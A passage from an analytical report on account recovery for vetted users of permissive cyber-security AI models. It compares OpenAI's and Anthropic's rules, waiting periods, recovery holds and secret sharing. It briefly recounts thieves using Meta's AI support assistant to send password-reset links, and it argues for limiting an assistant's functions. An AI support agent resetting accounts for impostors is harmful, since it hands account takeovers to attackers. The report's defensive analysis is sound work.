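The software has to enforce the restriction. Clorox had a rule against resets without verification, and its support desk allegedly ignored it many times in one day. The tool that support agents use should not let them remove a key, whatever they believe about the caller. The same applies to an AI assistant, because limits on the functions it can call are a stronger barrier than its instructions.

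Meta's flaw shows how such limits can work. A function that sends a reset link to any address the assistant supplies is safe only if other code checks the address correctly every time. A function that accepts only the account name and always sends the link to the address on file does not need that check. Changing the address on file would then be a separate, more sensitive action that the assistant need not have access to.

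A desk with limited powers can still do most of its job. It can explain the recovery process and freeze a possibly stolen account. It can also reset a forgotten password, as long as signing in also requires a key that the desk can't replace. In Clorox's case, such a desk could still have given the impostor a new password, but the password alone would not have passed MFA.

The limit also protects account owners from their own requests. X's support staff correctly identified the SEC as their customer, but they weakened its account when they turned off multi-factor authentication at the agency's request.

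Employers usually let someone replace lost keys, since otherwise a broken device could lock an employee out for good. Giving that power to two or three administrators instead of the whole desk greatly reduces the number of people an impostor can approach, but it makes each administrator a more valuable target. The intruder at Clorox moved from an ordinary employee's account to an IT security employee's, and the same desk could reset both. An employer that restricts its desk therefore also needs to prevent it from resetting the administrators' accounts. Otherwise an impostor could take over an administrator's account and then replace any key in the firm.

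A genuine user who has lost every way of signing in may be able to prove who she is to any reasonable person, and the support desk will still be unable to help her. She can avoid this if she has set up a second hardware key or saved a recovery code, and an employer can offer a reset in person. A researcher who works alone has no employer to do this, and OpenAI limits what its own support staff can do for her.

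## What OpenAI and Anthropic do when a vetted user is locked out

A researcher who works alone and loses her security key depends on the AI company to restore her access. OpenAI publishes fairly detailed rules for that situation. Anthropic publishes strict security requirements for the organisations it approves, but its help pages contain almost nothing about getting a locked-out user back in. When the access belongs to a firm, both companies leave recovery largely to the firm.

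### OpenAI's rules for individuals

OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (30 April 2026) offered the setting to people attackers are likely to target, such as journalists, elected officials and dissidents. It remains optional for most ChatGPT users, but an individual who wants Daybreak Blue has to turn it on and pay for an eligible plan.

During set-up she registers her hardware key and second sign-in method and saves recovery keys. At least one of the two sign-in methods must work across devices. OpenAI then signs her out everywhere, and she signs back in with one of the new methods. From then on she can't sign in with her password or with codes sent by email or text, and she can't recover her account by email or text either. OpenAI also emails her about new sign-ins.

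In the notation used above, with K for the hardware key, K′ for her second sign-in method and R for a saved recovery key, the rule for her account is:

X ⇐ K ∨ K′ ∨ R

The mailbox (E), the phone number (S) and the support desk (D) are no longer available. She has to prepare each of the three remaining routes in advance.

If she picks a synced passkey as her second method, which OpenAI allows, the syncing company's recovery process becomes a way into her account. A second hardware key costs more but avoids this risk.

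### What she can do after a loss

The outcome depends on what the researcher has left. The table follows the rules that OpenAI publishes for Daybreak users.

| What she still has | Her way back in | Effect on Daybreak access |
|---|---|---|
| A second hardware key | She signs in with it | None, because the account still has a qualifying key |
| A passkey on a phone, laptop or password manager | She signs in with it | She can lose approval if the account has no qualifying hardware key |
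| Only a saved recovery key | She enters it, waits 48 hours and completes the recovery | Starting the recovery does not end her approval, but the account must still meet the hardware-key rule |
| Neither a sign-in method nor a recovery key | She may lose the account permanently | She loses the approval attached to that account |

OpenAI's support staff can explain the options, but they can't reset her password, turn off Advanced Account Security, or add or remove a sign-in method. Clorox's contractor allegedly had far wider powers over employees' accounts. In April, OpenAI said its staff would be unable to help with recovery at all. The main change in the current wording is that they can give advice.

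If a user loses her recovery keys, or thinks someone else has seen them, she can replace them in her security settings, which cancels the old set. She has to be signed in to do that, so she should check on them before she is locked out. OpenAI describes the 48-hour wait as a security measure, and it delays the account's owner as much as anyone else.

OpenAI judges eligibility by whether a qualifying key is on the account, and it can't tell when a registered key has been lost. A researcher who has lost her only hardware key but can still sign in with a passkey is better off registering a replacement before she deletes the old one. If she suspects theft, she may have to delete it immediately and risk losing her approval.

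### When the approval survives

OpenAI states that starting account recovery does not by itself remove Daybreak approval, and it does not list a new identity check among the recovery steps. A researcher who regains her account with a recovery key therefore keeps her access without showing her passport again, as long as the account still meets the hardware-key rule. Her recovery key is nearly as valuable as her hardware key, so she should store it as carefully.

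A vetted user can lose her approval if Advanced Account Security is off or her account has no qualifying hardware key. She then has to correct the settings, return to the application page and verify her identity again. Persona runs the verification, which checks a government document and signals such as the health of her device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI then reviews her application again and may refuse it. A lapsed subscription can also end her eligibility, but OpenAI specifies a repeat identity check only when the security setup was the cause.

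An honest user who turns off the setting by mistake may therefore face a stricter check than one who lost every credential and came back with a recovery key. A plausible reason is that OpenAI can see when an account has lost the protection its approval was based on, whereas a user with a valid recovery key has the evidence OpenAI told them to rely on. Whether OpenAI should also repeat the identity check after a recovery depends on how well such checks work.

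OpenAI also describes a less severe case, in which a user stays identity-verified but her access is suspended because her security setup falls short. She then follows the steps on her eligibility page. OpenAI doesn't explain what separates a suspension from a loss of approval that requires a new identity check, so a user can't tell in advance which one a lapse will lead to.

When someone turns off Advanced Account Security, OpenAI restores the weaker sign-in and recovery methods (passwords, emailed and texted codes, and email recovery) and deletes the recovery keys. Linking approval to security settings is useful here because the account can lose its Daybreak approval at the same time. An ordinary website that let users drop their strongest protection would usually leave the rest of the account unchanged.

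Users can also stop meeting the requirements because of a change at work. OpenAI does not offer Advanced Account Security on enterprise-managed accounts or on accounts whose email domain a company has verified and claimed. It may disable the setting if an account later becomes enterprise-managed. A researcher whose employer takes over her account could therefore lose her individual approval and have to seek access through the employer.

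Belonging to a workspace on Business, OpenAI's plan for smaller companies, doesn't exempt an individual Blue user from the hardware-key rule. But the workspace's setup may affect whether she can turn on Advanced Account Security. OpenAI tells users who receive the reminder but can't enrol to contact support.

### When verification itself goes wrong

By August 2026, OpenAI had found a technical fault in its verification process, and it removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised for what it called its own error and asked the owners to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. These users had not lost a key or a phone, but they faced much the same remedy as someone who had let their security setup lapse.

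At that time OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification. Users may now try again if the verification process offers another attempt, but support staff still can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. This prevents an impostor from talking staff into approval, but it also means staff can't approve a genuine researcher who fails the check.

### How ordinary accounts differ

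An ordinary OpenAI user who has lost every second factor can ask support to restore access, an option that a vetted individual gives up. Under OpenAI's *Managing multi-factor authentication (MFA)*, the ordinary user must go through a verification process that may take a few days. If she passes, support emails her a one-time login. She must then add a backup method she can use or turn MFA off.

With D for satisfying the support desk and E for the mailbox, this route is:

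X ⇐ D ∧ E

Requiring both is stricter than what many of the websites that Amft and colleagues tested do, where access to the user's mailbox was enough. OpenAI also grants the email login only once, which gives users a strong reason to set up a proper backup in case they lose their second factor again.

Advanced Account Security removes this route. This mainly hurts people who prepared badly, since a vetted user who saved nothing may not get back in, while an ordinary user still might. A vetted user who kept a recovery key can return after 48 hours, which may be sooner than an ordinary user gets through verification.

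In *How to change your email address*, OpenAI tells ordinary subscribers who can't sign in because they have lost access to their mailbox to cancel their subscription and open a new account. OpenAI can't transfer their old chat history or workspaces to the new account.

### A later deadline for a stricter rule

The hardware-key rule took several months to arrive, and its date changed twice. In April, OpenAI set a date of 1 June 2026 for individuals using its "most cyber capable and permissive models" to turn on Advanced Account Security, which accepts ordinary passkeys as well as hardware keys.

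By July the date was 1 September, and Biometric Update reported that members would need a hardware-backed passkey. Those who didn't comply could keep using ChatGPT, but only with standard model access. In an email to members, quoted in Liu's *OpenAI Trusted Access For Cyber's GPT-5.6 Daybreak-Blue Defensive Cyber Security Model*, OpenAI said the rule was needed because access to more permissive models could make these accounts "more attractive targets for threat actors".

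On 1 September Yubico (2026), which makes hardware keys and sells a discounted pair to OpenAI's users, announced that the requirement had taken effect for all members. OpenAI now says existing individual users had to comply by 1 October. The two statements are consistent if OpenAI applied the rule to new members in September and gave existing members another month, though it has not described the change that way.

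OpenAI gave no reason for either delay in its notices. Supply may have played a part, since Yubico was extending its offer to ten more countries, including Japan, Australia and Mexico, on the day of the September deadline. The requirement had also become stricter since April, when members could have met it with passkeys on devices they already owned. Now some members had to buy a security key, and all of them had to keep track of one.

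### What Anthropic requires at each level

Anthropic relies mainly on attestation, in which customers formally declare that certain controls are in place. When the MFA rule for Defense Access tightens on 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also stop allowing static or long-lived API keys at that level. It recommends moving to Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the system that runs it and receives a short-lived credential.

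An API key works without its owner signing in, so a program that uses one keeps running while the owner is locked out. If a thief has copied the key, the thief can also keep using it after the owner recovers her sign-in, until the key expires or someone revokes it. Under Anthropic's seven-day limit on keys, a key stolen before the recovery can work for at most seven days afterward, and the December rule should shorten that time further.

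On top of the controls described earlier, Red Team Access requires accounts on the company's own email domain and limits on outbound network traffic. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

The company-domain rule has the most direct effect on recovery. It ties each user to an email address that the firm controls, and Anthropic doesn't let users change an account's address. The firm can close the mailbox of someone who leaves and restore the mailbox of a current employee who can't get in. The firm's IT staff therefore have to determine whether a person asking for access still works there.

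The caps on users at the two higher levels help with that decision, since an administrator can personally know 25 colleagues, the limit for Specialized Access. The caps can also cause a lockout. In the Console, every organisation administrator counts towards the cap, and a firm that exceeds it loses the special access in all its workspaces until the number falls. If a firm at its limit created a second account for a locked-out employee before removing the first, its whole team could lose that access.

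### What Anthropic offers a user who can't sign in

An individual Claude user has no password or hardware key registered with Anthropic to lose. As of August 2026, Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account* listed two ways to sign in, with a Google account or with an emailed link. Anthropic's *Log in to your Console account* listed the same two for the developers' site, except that members of firms with single sign-on log in through their employer's system.

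A researcher with Defense Access who loses her phone is therefore locked out only if she needs it to open her Google account or mailbox. If she does, she recovers that account through Google or her mail provider, and Anthropic sees only a normal sign-in. Her vetted access is about as secure as that account and about as easy to recover.

It isn't entirely clear which security rules bind her. Anthropic words the MFA requirement as something "your organization" attests, and lists no separate sign-in rule for individuals. But Anthropic also calls the unit that holds any customer's account an "organization", so an independent researcher could reasonably read the requirement as applying to her. If the December rule does cover her, she would presumably meet it by protecting her Google account or mailbox with a passkey, because her Claude account has no sign-in credential of its own.

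Anthropic's *How to get support* lists what staff can do for someone who can't log in, and restoring access is not on the list. Staff can delete the account, export its data and, after confirming details of the account and the payment method, help with the subscription. That help includes locating login information, cancelling the plan and checking whether a refund is due.

Anthropic's pages on the Cyber Verification Program and on identity verification also don't cover lost access. They set no waiting period and don't explain whether a vetted user must prove her identity again after a lockout. Anthropic may have an internal procedure or decide such cases one at a time, but users can't plan for a lockout without knowing the rules. OpenAI's users at least know that they need a recovery key.

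Anthropic's published rules indirectly settle the case where the researcher loses her mailbox for good. She can't move the account to a new address, and approval doesn't carry over to another account, so she would probably have to open a new account and apply again, with a new identity check. Given Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access, she might be back at work fairly soon. This amounts to refusal followed by re-proofing, although Anthropic did not write it as a recovery policy.

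### When a firm holds the access

In April OpenAI let organisations attest that their single sign-on included phishing-resistant authentication, as an alternative to Advanced Account Security. A firm's attestation is much weaker evidence than an individual's hardware key, which OpenAI checks automatically.

Firms can't simply apply the rules for individuals to their staff, because Advanced Account Security isn't available on enterprise-managed accounts. OpenAI also has no setting that lets an administrator require MFA across a workspace, and it requires single sign-on only for Daybreak Red, according to its onboarding guide. A Blue firm that wants every user to have a strong sign-in therefore has to enforce it through its own systems.

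| | OpenAI, individual | OpenAI, organisation | Anthropic, individual | Anthropic, organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels open to applicants | Blue | Blue and Red | Defense | Defense, Red Team and Specialized |
| Sign-in rule | Advanced Account Security with a hardware key | Enforced single sign-on for Red | No separate rule in the help pages | MFA, which must resist phishing at the higher levels now and at Defense from 15 December 2026 |
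| Who checks the sign-in's strength | OpenAI | Mainly the firm | Google or the mail provider | The firm, though the Console checks some settings |
| Way back after a loss | Another registered method, or a recovery key and a 48-hour wait | The firm's administrators or support desk | Recovery of the Google account or mailbox | The firm's administrators or support desk |
| New identity check | After losing the required security setup | No rule in the help pages | No rule for lockouts; a new application includes one | No rule in the help pages |

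Anthropic's support process also relies on the firm. An ordinary member of a Team or Enterprise plan who asks for help reaches Fin, an AI support agent. If Fin can't solve the problem, an owner of the plan, or someone else appointed by an Enterprise firm, can contact Anthropic's staff on the member's behalf. The staff then hear from someone the firm already trusts, who is a better source than an unknown caller. A small firm whose only owner is locked out has no one who can make that contact.

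At OpenAI, only an owner of the firm's API organisation can turn Daybreak on for a project, and only a workspace owner can assign it to staff. If a firm's sole owner lost her sign-in, her colleagues could keep working, but nobody could add or remove vetted users until the firm restored her account, even if one of them reported a stolen laptop.

Dartmouth, a US college, can help its users recover their Claude accounts. When someone there changes email address, the new address leads to a different account. The help desk can temporarily switch the person back to the old address so that they can log in to the original account and copy out their work. These accounts are not vetted, and the service is sensible, but it is possible because the help desk controls the address. A security firm that signs in to Claude by email would have the same control and could do the same.

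When vetted users reach a model through a cloud platform, account recovery also involves the cloud provider. Anthropic offers vetted access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and OpenAI offers Daybreak through Amazon's. To use Claude this way, a firm links its cloud account to its Anthropic account and shows that it administers both. Its staff then use the model with credentials from the cloud provider, and an employee who loses those credentials turns to the firm's cloud administrators. If the administrators lose theirs, they go through the provider's recovery process.

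The published requirements barely cover the people who carry out these recoveries. Anthropic's lists cover users' credentials, devices and backgrounds, and OpenAI's guide covers single sign-on. Neither sets rules for how a firm's support desk should identify a caller or who may replace an employee's security key. Anthropic requires everyone a firm adds to the programme to meet its security conditions, but a support agent who can reset a user's credentials doesn't need to be in the programme. At Clorox, the support agents who could reset credentials worked for a contractor.

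Developers could also ask firms to attest that only a few named administrators can replace a vetted user's credentials. This would be as hard to check as the other attestations, but it would make firms examine a part of their security that neither company mentions in its published requirements.

Some existing controls limit the harm from a mistaken reset without requiring anyone to judge whether the caller is genuine. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses that the firm has registered. Anthropic's rule on organisation-controlled devices could have a similar effect if the firm configures its sign-in system to refuse any other device. An impostor who obtained a new password and key from the support desk would then still need a company laptop.

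## Delaying recovery or refusing it

A provider that takes recovery decisions away from its support desk must still decide what to do when a user loses her key. It can delay recovery to see whether anyone objects, or refuse it. OpenAI does both. Vetted individuals with a recovery key wait 48 hours, and those who have lost every means of signing in and recovering their accounts may never get them back.

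### How a waiting period works

A service with a waiting period logs each recovery request and warns the account's owner through contact details it already holds. The claimant gets control of the account when the period ends, unless the owner cancels the request first.

Delaying recovery works because, when an impostor requests it, the real account holder usually still has her key, phone and mailbox, so she can see the warning and object. A researcher who has really lost her credentials has no reason to object to her own request. The service's staff therefore don't have to judge whether the person asking is telling the truth.

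The warning must go through a channel that the claimant doesn't control. The three sites that made Amft and colleagues wait sent their reminders to the mailbox the researchers had used to make the request. An intruder in that mailbox could have deleted the reminders before the owner saw them. npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages that GitHub runs, alerts the previous address when the email address on one of its most important accounts changes, according to GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026).

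The owner also needs a way to cancel a recovery, and the service has to decide who may use it. If any signed-in browser can cancel, a thief with a stolen session token could block every genuine request the owner makes. Freezing the account after every objection would let a stranger lock her out by filing requests that she objects to. A service could let the owner cancel outright if she has just signed in with her hardware key, and freeze the account only when the objection comes from an older session.

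OpenAI emails users of Advanced Account Security about new sign-ins, but its published recovery steps mention neither an alert when someone enters a recovery key nor a way to cancel the recovery during the 48-hour wait. Without both, a wait slows a thief down but gives the owner little chance to act.

Some owners can't object to a recovery request during the delay. A thief who takes a bag containing the owner's phone, laptop and security key also has the devices that would show the warning. According to *SoK* (2024), a review of sign-in methods for end-to-end encrypted services, a delay with notice is essential when a user's contacts can help restore her account, but it gives no protection once the owner has died.

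### A simple model of the wait

How much a wait protects an account depends on how often the owner looks at her alerts. Suppose she looks at random moments, λ times a day on average, and cancels every fraudulent request she sees. Divide a wait of T days into n short slices. The chance that she looks during any one slice is about λT/n, so the chance that she misses all of them is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches:

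P(miss) = e^(−λT)

If she looks once a day on average, her chance of missing an alert for 48 hours is e^(−2), or about 14%. If she looks once a week, it is e^(−2/7), or about 75%.

| Length of wait | Chance of missing the alert, looking once a day | Chance of missing the alert, looking once a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 99% |
| 24 hours | 37% | 87% |
| 48 hours | 14% | 75% |
| 72 hours | 5% | 65% |
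| 7 days | 0.1% | 37% |
| 14 days | Under 0.01% | 14% |

Reducing the chance to 1% would require a wait of 4.6 days for the daily reader and 32 days for the weekly one. Few people would accept a month without their account, so a longer wait is a poor way to protect an inattentive owner.

Alerting a second person works much better. If two people look independently, their rates add, and the chance that both miss the alert is e^(−(λ₁+λ₂)T). If the owner looks once a week and a colleague looks once a day, a fraudulent request has about a 10% chance of surviving 48 hours, compared with 75% when only the owner is alerted. If both look daily, the chance is about 2%. The colleague needs only the power to stop a recovery, which is much less dangerous to give out than the power to approve one.

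The second alert helps less if both people are likely to miss it for the same reason, such as a company holiday. An intruder who controls the company's mail system could hide both alerts, so at least one should go through a separate channel.

The model assumes that people check their mail at random moments. This overstates the risk in ordinary weeks for a researcher who reads her mail every morning, since she would never miss a 48-hour window, but understates it when she is on holiday. If she checks at random moments, once a day on average, but reads nothing for four weeks of the year, a request made at a random time gets through about 20% of the time. An impostor who knows when she is away can succeed far more often, and security researchers often announce which conferences they will attend. A service could reduce this advantage by letting her lengthen the waiting period before she travels.

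### Seeing an alert and acting on it

The model also assumes that an owner who sees a warning responds to it. Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2022) tested a similar assumption in *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*. They recruited people in the United States for what they said was a psychology study and had each participant create an account with a personal email address. A week later, 119 of the participants received an email about a sign-in they had not made.

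About two-thirds of participants read their notification immediately, and most of the rest read it within hours. Yet only 26 of the 119 (22%) changed their password in the 48 hours allowed. Most participants understood that someone had signed in. Of those who did nothing, some described a spontaneous reaction, 14 thought the email looked suspicious, and 11 believed the sign-in was their own.

Let a stand for the chance that an owner who sees an alert acts on it. The chance that an impostor gets through then becomes:

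1 − a(1 − e^(−λT))

If 22% of owners would act on a warning they had read, and owners look once a day, an impostor succeeds about 81% of the time after a 48-hour wait. Even an endless wait would lower that only to 78%, because the other owners would read the warning and do nothing.

Vetted researchers are probably much more likely to react to an alert than the study's participants were. The accounts in the study mattered little to the participants, although only seven people gave the artificial setting as a reason for not reacting. The email also described a completed sign-in and asked for a new password, which takes more effort than pressing a button to cancel a request. Security professionals should also find such a message easier to interpret than the general public. Still, the result suggests that a service would gain more from a clear alert with an obvious way to object than from another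 day's delay. The alerts also need to be rare, since Markert and colleagues warn that users pay less attention when services send one for almost every sign-in.

### Delays in use

Apple requires a wait of only one hour, probably because people notice a stolen phone quickly and don't need an alert. According to Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone*, a user who wants to change her Apple Account password while away from familiar places must pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour and pass the check again. Apple says the wait is meant to give a victim time to mark the phone as lost and secure her account. Fleishman's *Stolen Device Protection may protect you from accessing your own device* traces the feature to reports in the *Wall Street Journal* about thieves who had learned a victim's passcode and used it to lock the owner out of the Apple Account. Besides waiting the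 hour, a thief now needs the owner's face or finger.

Google's *Why your account recovery request is delayed* explains that the wait ranges from a few hours to a number of days, depending on the risk Google sees in the request. Google notifies the owner through the contact details on file, and the owner can deny the request. The delay may be longer for someone who has turned on two-step verification, which makes sense because a fraudulent recovery would undo more protection. A genuine claimant may get back in sooner by trying again from a device where she normally signs in.

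Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?*, examined Google's rules with four test accounts between October 2021 and March 2022. In one set-up, a claimant who controlled the owner's phone number, S, and used a browser that Google recognised, B, could have a reset link sent to a new email address after 48 hours. Google notified the owner in the meantime. If N stands for 48 hours without an objection, the rule was:

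X ⇐ S ∧ B ∧ N

The phone number was not enough to recover an account from an unfamiliar browser, however long the claimant was prepared to wait. Google therefore used the delay to supplement other evidence, not to replace it. The rules could also change from day to day for the same account and browser, so an owner could not be sure in advance that this route would work.

Apple, Google and GitHub explain why they delay sensitive changes, but they don't say how many thefts the delays have prevented. Fleishman found no comprehensive police data on how common the iPhone thefts were, and Apple has released none. The tests by Amft and colleagues don't show how well delays stop thefts either, because no rival owner objected during the wait and the researchers got their accounts back when it ended. The case for delays therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how thefts unfold.

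Delaying resets and warning account owners could also help a service notice an attack sooner. Thieves used Meta's support assistant for 44 days before Meta noticed. Suppose Meta had held each reset for a day or two and sent a warning to the address on file. Even if only 22% of owners reacted, 100 fraudulent resets would have led to about 22 complaints, which could have alerted Meta if someone there read them.

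Delays also hinder honest users. The University System of New Hampshire tells users in *Mobile* that Apple's delay makes them wait an hour before routine troubleshooting steps such as signing out of an account. Fleishman, who works from home, reports that his phone has several times treated his house as an unfamiliar place.

### Refusing recovery altogether

Under GitHub's *Recovering your account if you lose your 2FA credentials*, support staff won't restore an account that has two-factor authentication if its owner can't use any recovery method. The owner loses the account permanently, but can keep the history of code contributions by moving the email address to another account. GitHub's support staff described the same policy in a December 2017 message, which Stinner (2017) forwarded to a Python mailing list in *What happens if I loose my password, 2FA key and recovery key*.

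GitHub refuses recovery only after several alternatives have failed. A user who has lost both her second factor and her recovery codes can still request recovery with a code sent to her mailbox and either a device she has used before or a cryptographic key or access token she had already set up. Staff review the request within three business days. They don't make exceptions for people who have only a mailbox and a good explanation.

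When a service refuses recovery, an impostor has nobody to persuade, and the service doesn't have to distinguish an honest user who has no evidence left from an impostor who never had any. The main weakness of refusal is that people often don't know about the rule until they need help. Of the 71 sites that Amft and colleagues tested, 16 explicitly warned users during set-up that they could lose the account permanently, and 13 did so in their help pages. Another 35 mentioned account loss in vaguer terms, without presenting it as certain.

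Amft and colleagues also point out that a lockout may drive users away from a service or put them off multi-factor authentication. A vetted individual can't skip the hardware key, but she can guard against permanent lockout by keeping her recovery keys in several places, which raises the risk of theft.

Refusing recovery is less harsh for vetted users than for many other account holders, because the provider can check their identity again. A researcher who loses her OpenAI account for good could presumably open a new one, register new keys and apply again, though approval would not be guaranteed. She would lose her stored conversations and any unfinished work kept only in the old account.

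### How often people lose their way in

The best public figure for complete lockouts comes from PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. Maria (2026), in *Dispatch from PyPI Land*, reports that PyPI resolved 2,221 account recovery cases in 2025 and has more than a million users. That is at most one case per 450 users. The true rate among active users is probably higher, since many registered accounts are idle and some people who lose access never ask for help. But some of the cases may have come from an old backlog.

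GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports a much higher rate of smaller problems. GitHub asked users to check their second factor 28 days after setup, and the check helped 25% of them fix a mistake or replace a factor they had lost. Most of those people would not have been locked out immediately, but some would have discovered the problem only when they needed to sign in. A vetted-access provider could easily send a similar prompt, asking each researcher to sign in once with her backup hardware key and confirm that she can still find her recovery keys.

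After GitHub began requiring a second factor, support tickets about two-factor authentication fell by a third and recovery tickets that needed substantial human work fell by 54%, even though nearly 95% of the code contributors who received the requirement in 2023 had complied. GitHub credits its preparation and automated checks, and found that users had become 47% more likely to set up two or more methods. But its users could choose text messages or an app, so the result may not carry over to a programme that requires hardware keys.

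A vetting programme is small enough to investigate every lockout instead of refusing recovery. At one lockout a year per 450 people, a programme with 10,000 vetted individuals would have about 22 cases a year. If hardware keys made lockouts ten times as common, it would have about 220, which is still less than one per working day. A website with hundreds of millions of users may have too many cases to examine each one, and so have to choose between automated recovery and refusal.

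### What a lockout costs

Slow recovery can do nearly as much harm as refusal. PyPI's recovery backlog had reached four months when Maria started work in July 2024, and its staff now look at a new request within about a day and a half on average. A month before she started, oxy-zy (2024) complained on Python's forum that a recovery request had been stuck for three weeks. A reply pointed to an earlier post by someone who had broken a phone, lost the codes on it and waited more than three months. A shortage of staff caused these delays, and users had to wait without the protection that a deliberate waiting period is designed to give.

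In *Locked out by broken TOTP, no recovery code offered, no working fallback*, a paying user of an ordinary OpenAI account describes an authenticator app that never produced codes. The user was still signed in on other devices, but every change to the security settings required a code from the same app. That rule stops a thief with a stolen session from adding a credential, but here it also stopped the owner from replacing a broken one. The user reports paying for a subscription that no longer worked, losing the chat history and having work interrupted. This is one person's report, and OpenAI now describes a verification process for such cases.

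OpenAI removed some individual Daybreak Blue approvals because of its own technical fault, so those vetted users kept their accounts but lost their special access. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one person whose access had worked for almost two months cancelled a subscription after support staff said they could not override the result. Another had spent several months on the problem and refused to send screen recordings that contained sensitive information. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user reported exchanging more than 20 messages with AI support without regaining access. The threads attract people with complaints and may mix several faults, so they don't show how many users were affected.

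A lockout would do the most harm during an attack on the organisation that a vetted user is defending. Clorox says it found its intruder within three hours, and much of the urgent work after an intrusion falls in the first day or two. A responder who waits 48 hours for access could miss most of that work. No public report seems to describe a lockout from a vetted AI model having this effect, and a firm with several approved users could continue without one of them. A researcher working alone could fall back on a public model, though it would refuse more requests.

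An exemption for emergencies is hard to design. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping a project's software components up to date, now waits three days before proposing new releases, so that others have time to spot malicious ones. It can exempt security fixes from the wait because each fix corresponds to a published flaw. A model provider would usually have only the claimant's word that her emergency is real, so it would do better to have firms name several vetted responders in advance.

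### Returning the account before the privilege

A service can let the claimant sign in immediately but withhold the account's most dangerous powers until a set period ends or she passes a further check.

npm has adopted the timed version. In June 2026 it began putting the accounts behind its most widely used packages into a read-only state for 72 hours whenever someone changed the email address or used a recovery code. In recent attacks, intruders had changed an account's address, created a new access token and published malicious versions of the owner's packages. In September npm extended the hold to every account after a sign-in with a recovery code, as GitHub's *npm extends recovery-code security holds to all accounts* (2026) announced. The user can sign in, browse and install packages straight away, but she can't publish or create tokens until the hold ends. Some cryptocurrency exchanges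 do something similar when they pause withdrawals for a day or so after a customer resets a password.

These holds still depend on the owner noticing her alerts. npm restores full powers automatically after 72 hours, with no further confirmation. Under the model above, an impostor would get those powers about 5% of the time if the owner checks her alerts once a day, and 65% of the time if she checks once a week.

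Requiring a further check before restoring the privilege reduces that dependence. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that an impostor has a 5% chance of passing the check, independent of whether the owner sees the alert. The check and a 48-hour wait together cut the impostor's chance from 14% to 0.7% for the daily reader, and from 75% to about 4% for the weekly one. The provider can also use a slower and stricter check, because the honest user already has her ordinary account back.

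Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a rule like this for recovery. But OpenAI already withdraws Daybreak access when an account's security settings lapse, without deleting the account or its existing chats. Those rules would need only a modest change to also suspend access after a recovery with a saved key, until the user passes another identity check.

A hold would have to cover more than requests to the restricted model. npm also blocks changes to teams and package visibility, and a vetted account would need similar limits on creating API keys, adding users and changing contact details. Otherwise an impostor could use the waiting time to prepare other ways in.

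Stored work is harder to deal with. Packages on a public registry are open to everyone, so an impostor who can only read an npm account learns fairly little. But a vetted researcher's past conversations may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, which could be as valuable to a thief as the model itself. If the provider hides them during the hold, an honest researcher loses access to her notes when she may need them most. The user who reported losing Daybreak Blue also got an error when trying to open old chats in Codex. For most vetted accounts, the safer choice is probably to return an ordinary workspace at once and keep both the history and the restricted model locked until the check is complete. Researchers who need their notes in an emergency could keep their own encrypted copy outside the account.

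## Sharing the power to recover among several custodians

A researcher who stores copies of her recovery key in several places is less likely to lose it, but each copy is another one a thief could find. She can reduce both risks by dividing the power to recover among custodians, who may be people or institutions, so that recovery requires several of them but not all. No single custodian can reopen the account, and she can still recover it if one is unavailable.

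Such schemes are described by two numbers: there are n custodians, and any k of them are enough. In the simplest version the service does the counting. The researcher names five people in advance. If she is locked out she contacts them, each one signs in and confirms that the request is hers, and the service restores her account once three have done so. With C for convincing one custodian, the rule is:

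X ⇐ any 3 of C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄, C₅

If only one of the five custodians has to approve a recovery (k = 1), the account has five alternative ways in and, by the weakest-link argument, is only as secure as the weakest of them. If k is 5, all five have to agree.

### Splitting a secret into shares

If a service enforces the threshold by counting approvals, the service or an intruder in its systems can bypass the count. A cryptographic threshold doesn't depend on the service to enforce it. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret into n shares so that any k of them rebuild it and fewer than k reveal nothing. Unit 221B's *how to share a secret secretly* (2021), a security firm's introduction to the method, repeats Shamir's claim that the secret stays recoverable and secure even if half the shares are lost and thieves have seen all but one of the rest. With five shares and a threshold of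 three, for example, two shares could be lost and two of the other three exposed.

The method relies on a fact about curves. Two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. For a threshold of three, the owner of a secret s picks two random numbers, a and b, and forms:

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

Custodian number 1 receives f(1), custodian number 2 receives f(2), and so on. The secret is f(0), which nobody receives.

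The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number. Take the prime 13, the secret 5, a = 4 and b = 2. Then f(1) is 11, and f(2) is 21, which leaves a remainder of 8. The five shares are 11, 8, 9, 1 and 10. If custodians 1, 2 and 3 come together, they can calculate:

3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 33 − 24 + 9 = 18

Dividing 18 by 13 leaves a remainder of 5, which is the secret. The combination works because the terms in a and b cancel. Any other three custodians can recover the secret the same way, using different multipliers.

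Custodians 1 and 2 together hold only the shares 11 and 8. If the secret were 0, the values a = 5 and b = 6 would have produced those shares. Each of the other twelve possible secrets also has one matching pair of values. Because the owner chose a and b at random, the two custodians learn nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have. Real systems use far larger primes so that nobody can guess the secret.

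A vetted researcher could split an OpenAI recovery key this way without asking OpenAI. But three custodians who combined their shares would have the whole key, as would any malware on the computer where she split or rebuilt it. *Mind the Gap* (Kacsmar, Komlo and colleagues, 2020) warns more generally that secret sharing in practice can fall short of its theoretical properties. Secret sharing also doesn't verify that the person collecting the shares is the researcher, so each custodian still has to judge that.

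### Choosing the threshold

Suppose, with invented figures, that an impostor who approaches all five custodians has a chance q = 5% of deceiving or compromising each one, and that each has a chance u = 10% of being unavailable when the real researcher needs help. If the custodians are independent, the chance of a wrongful recovery is the chance that at least k of them fall:

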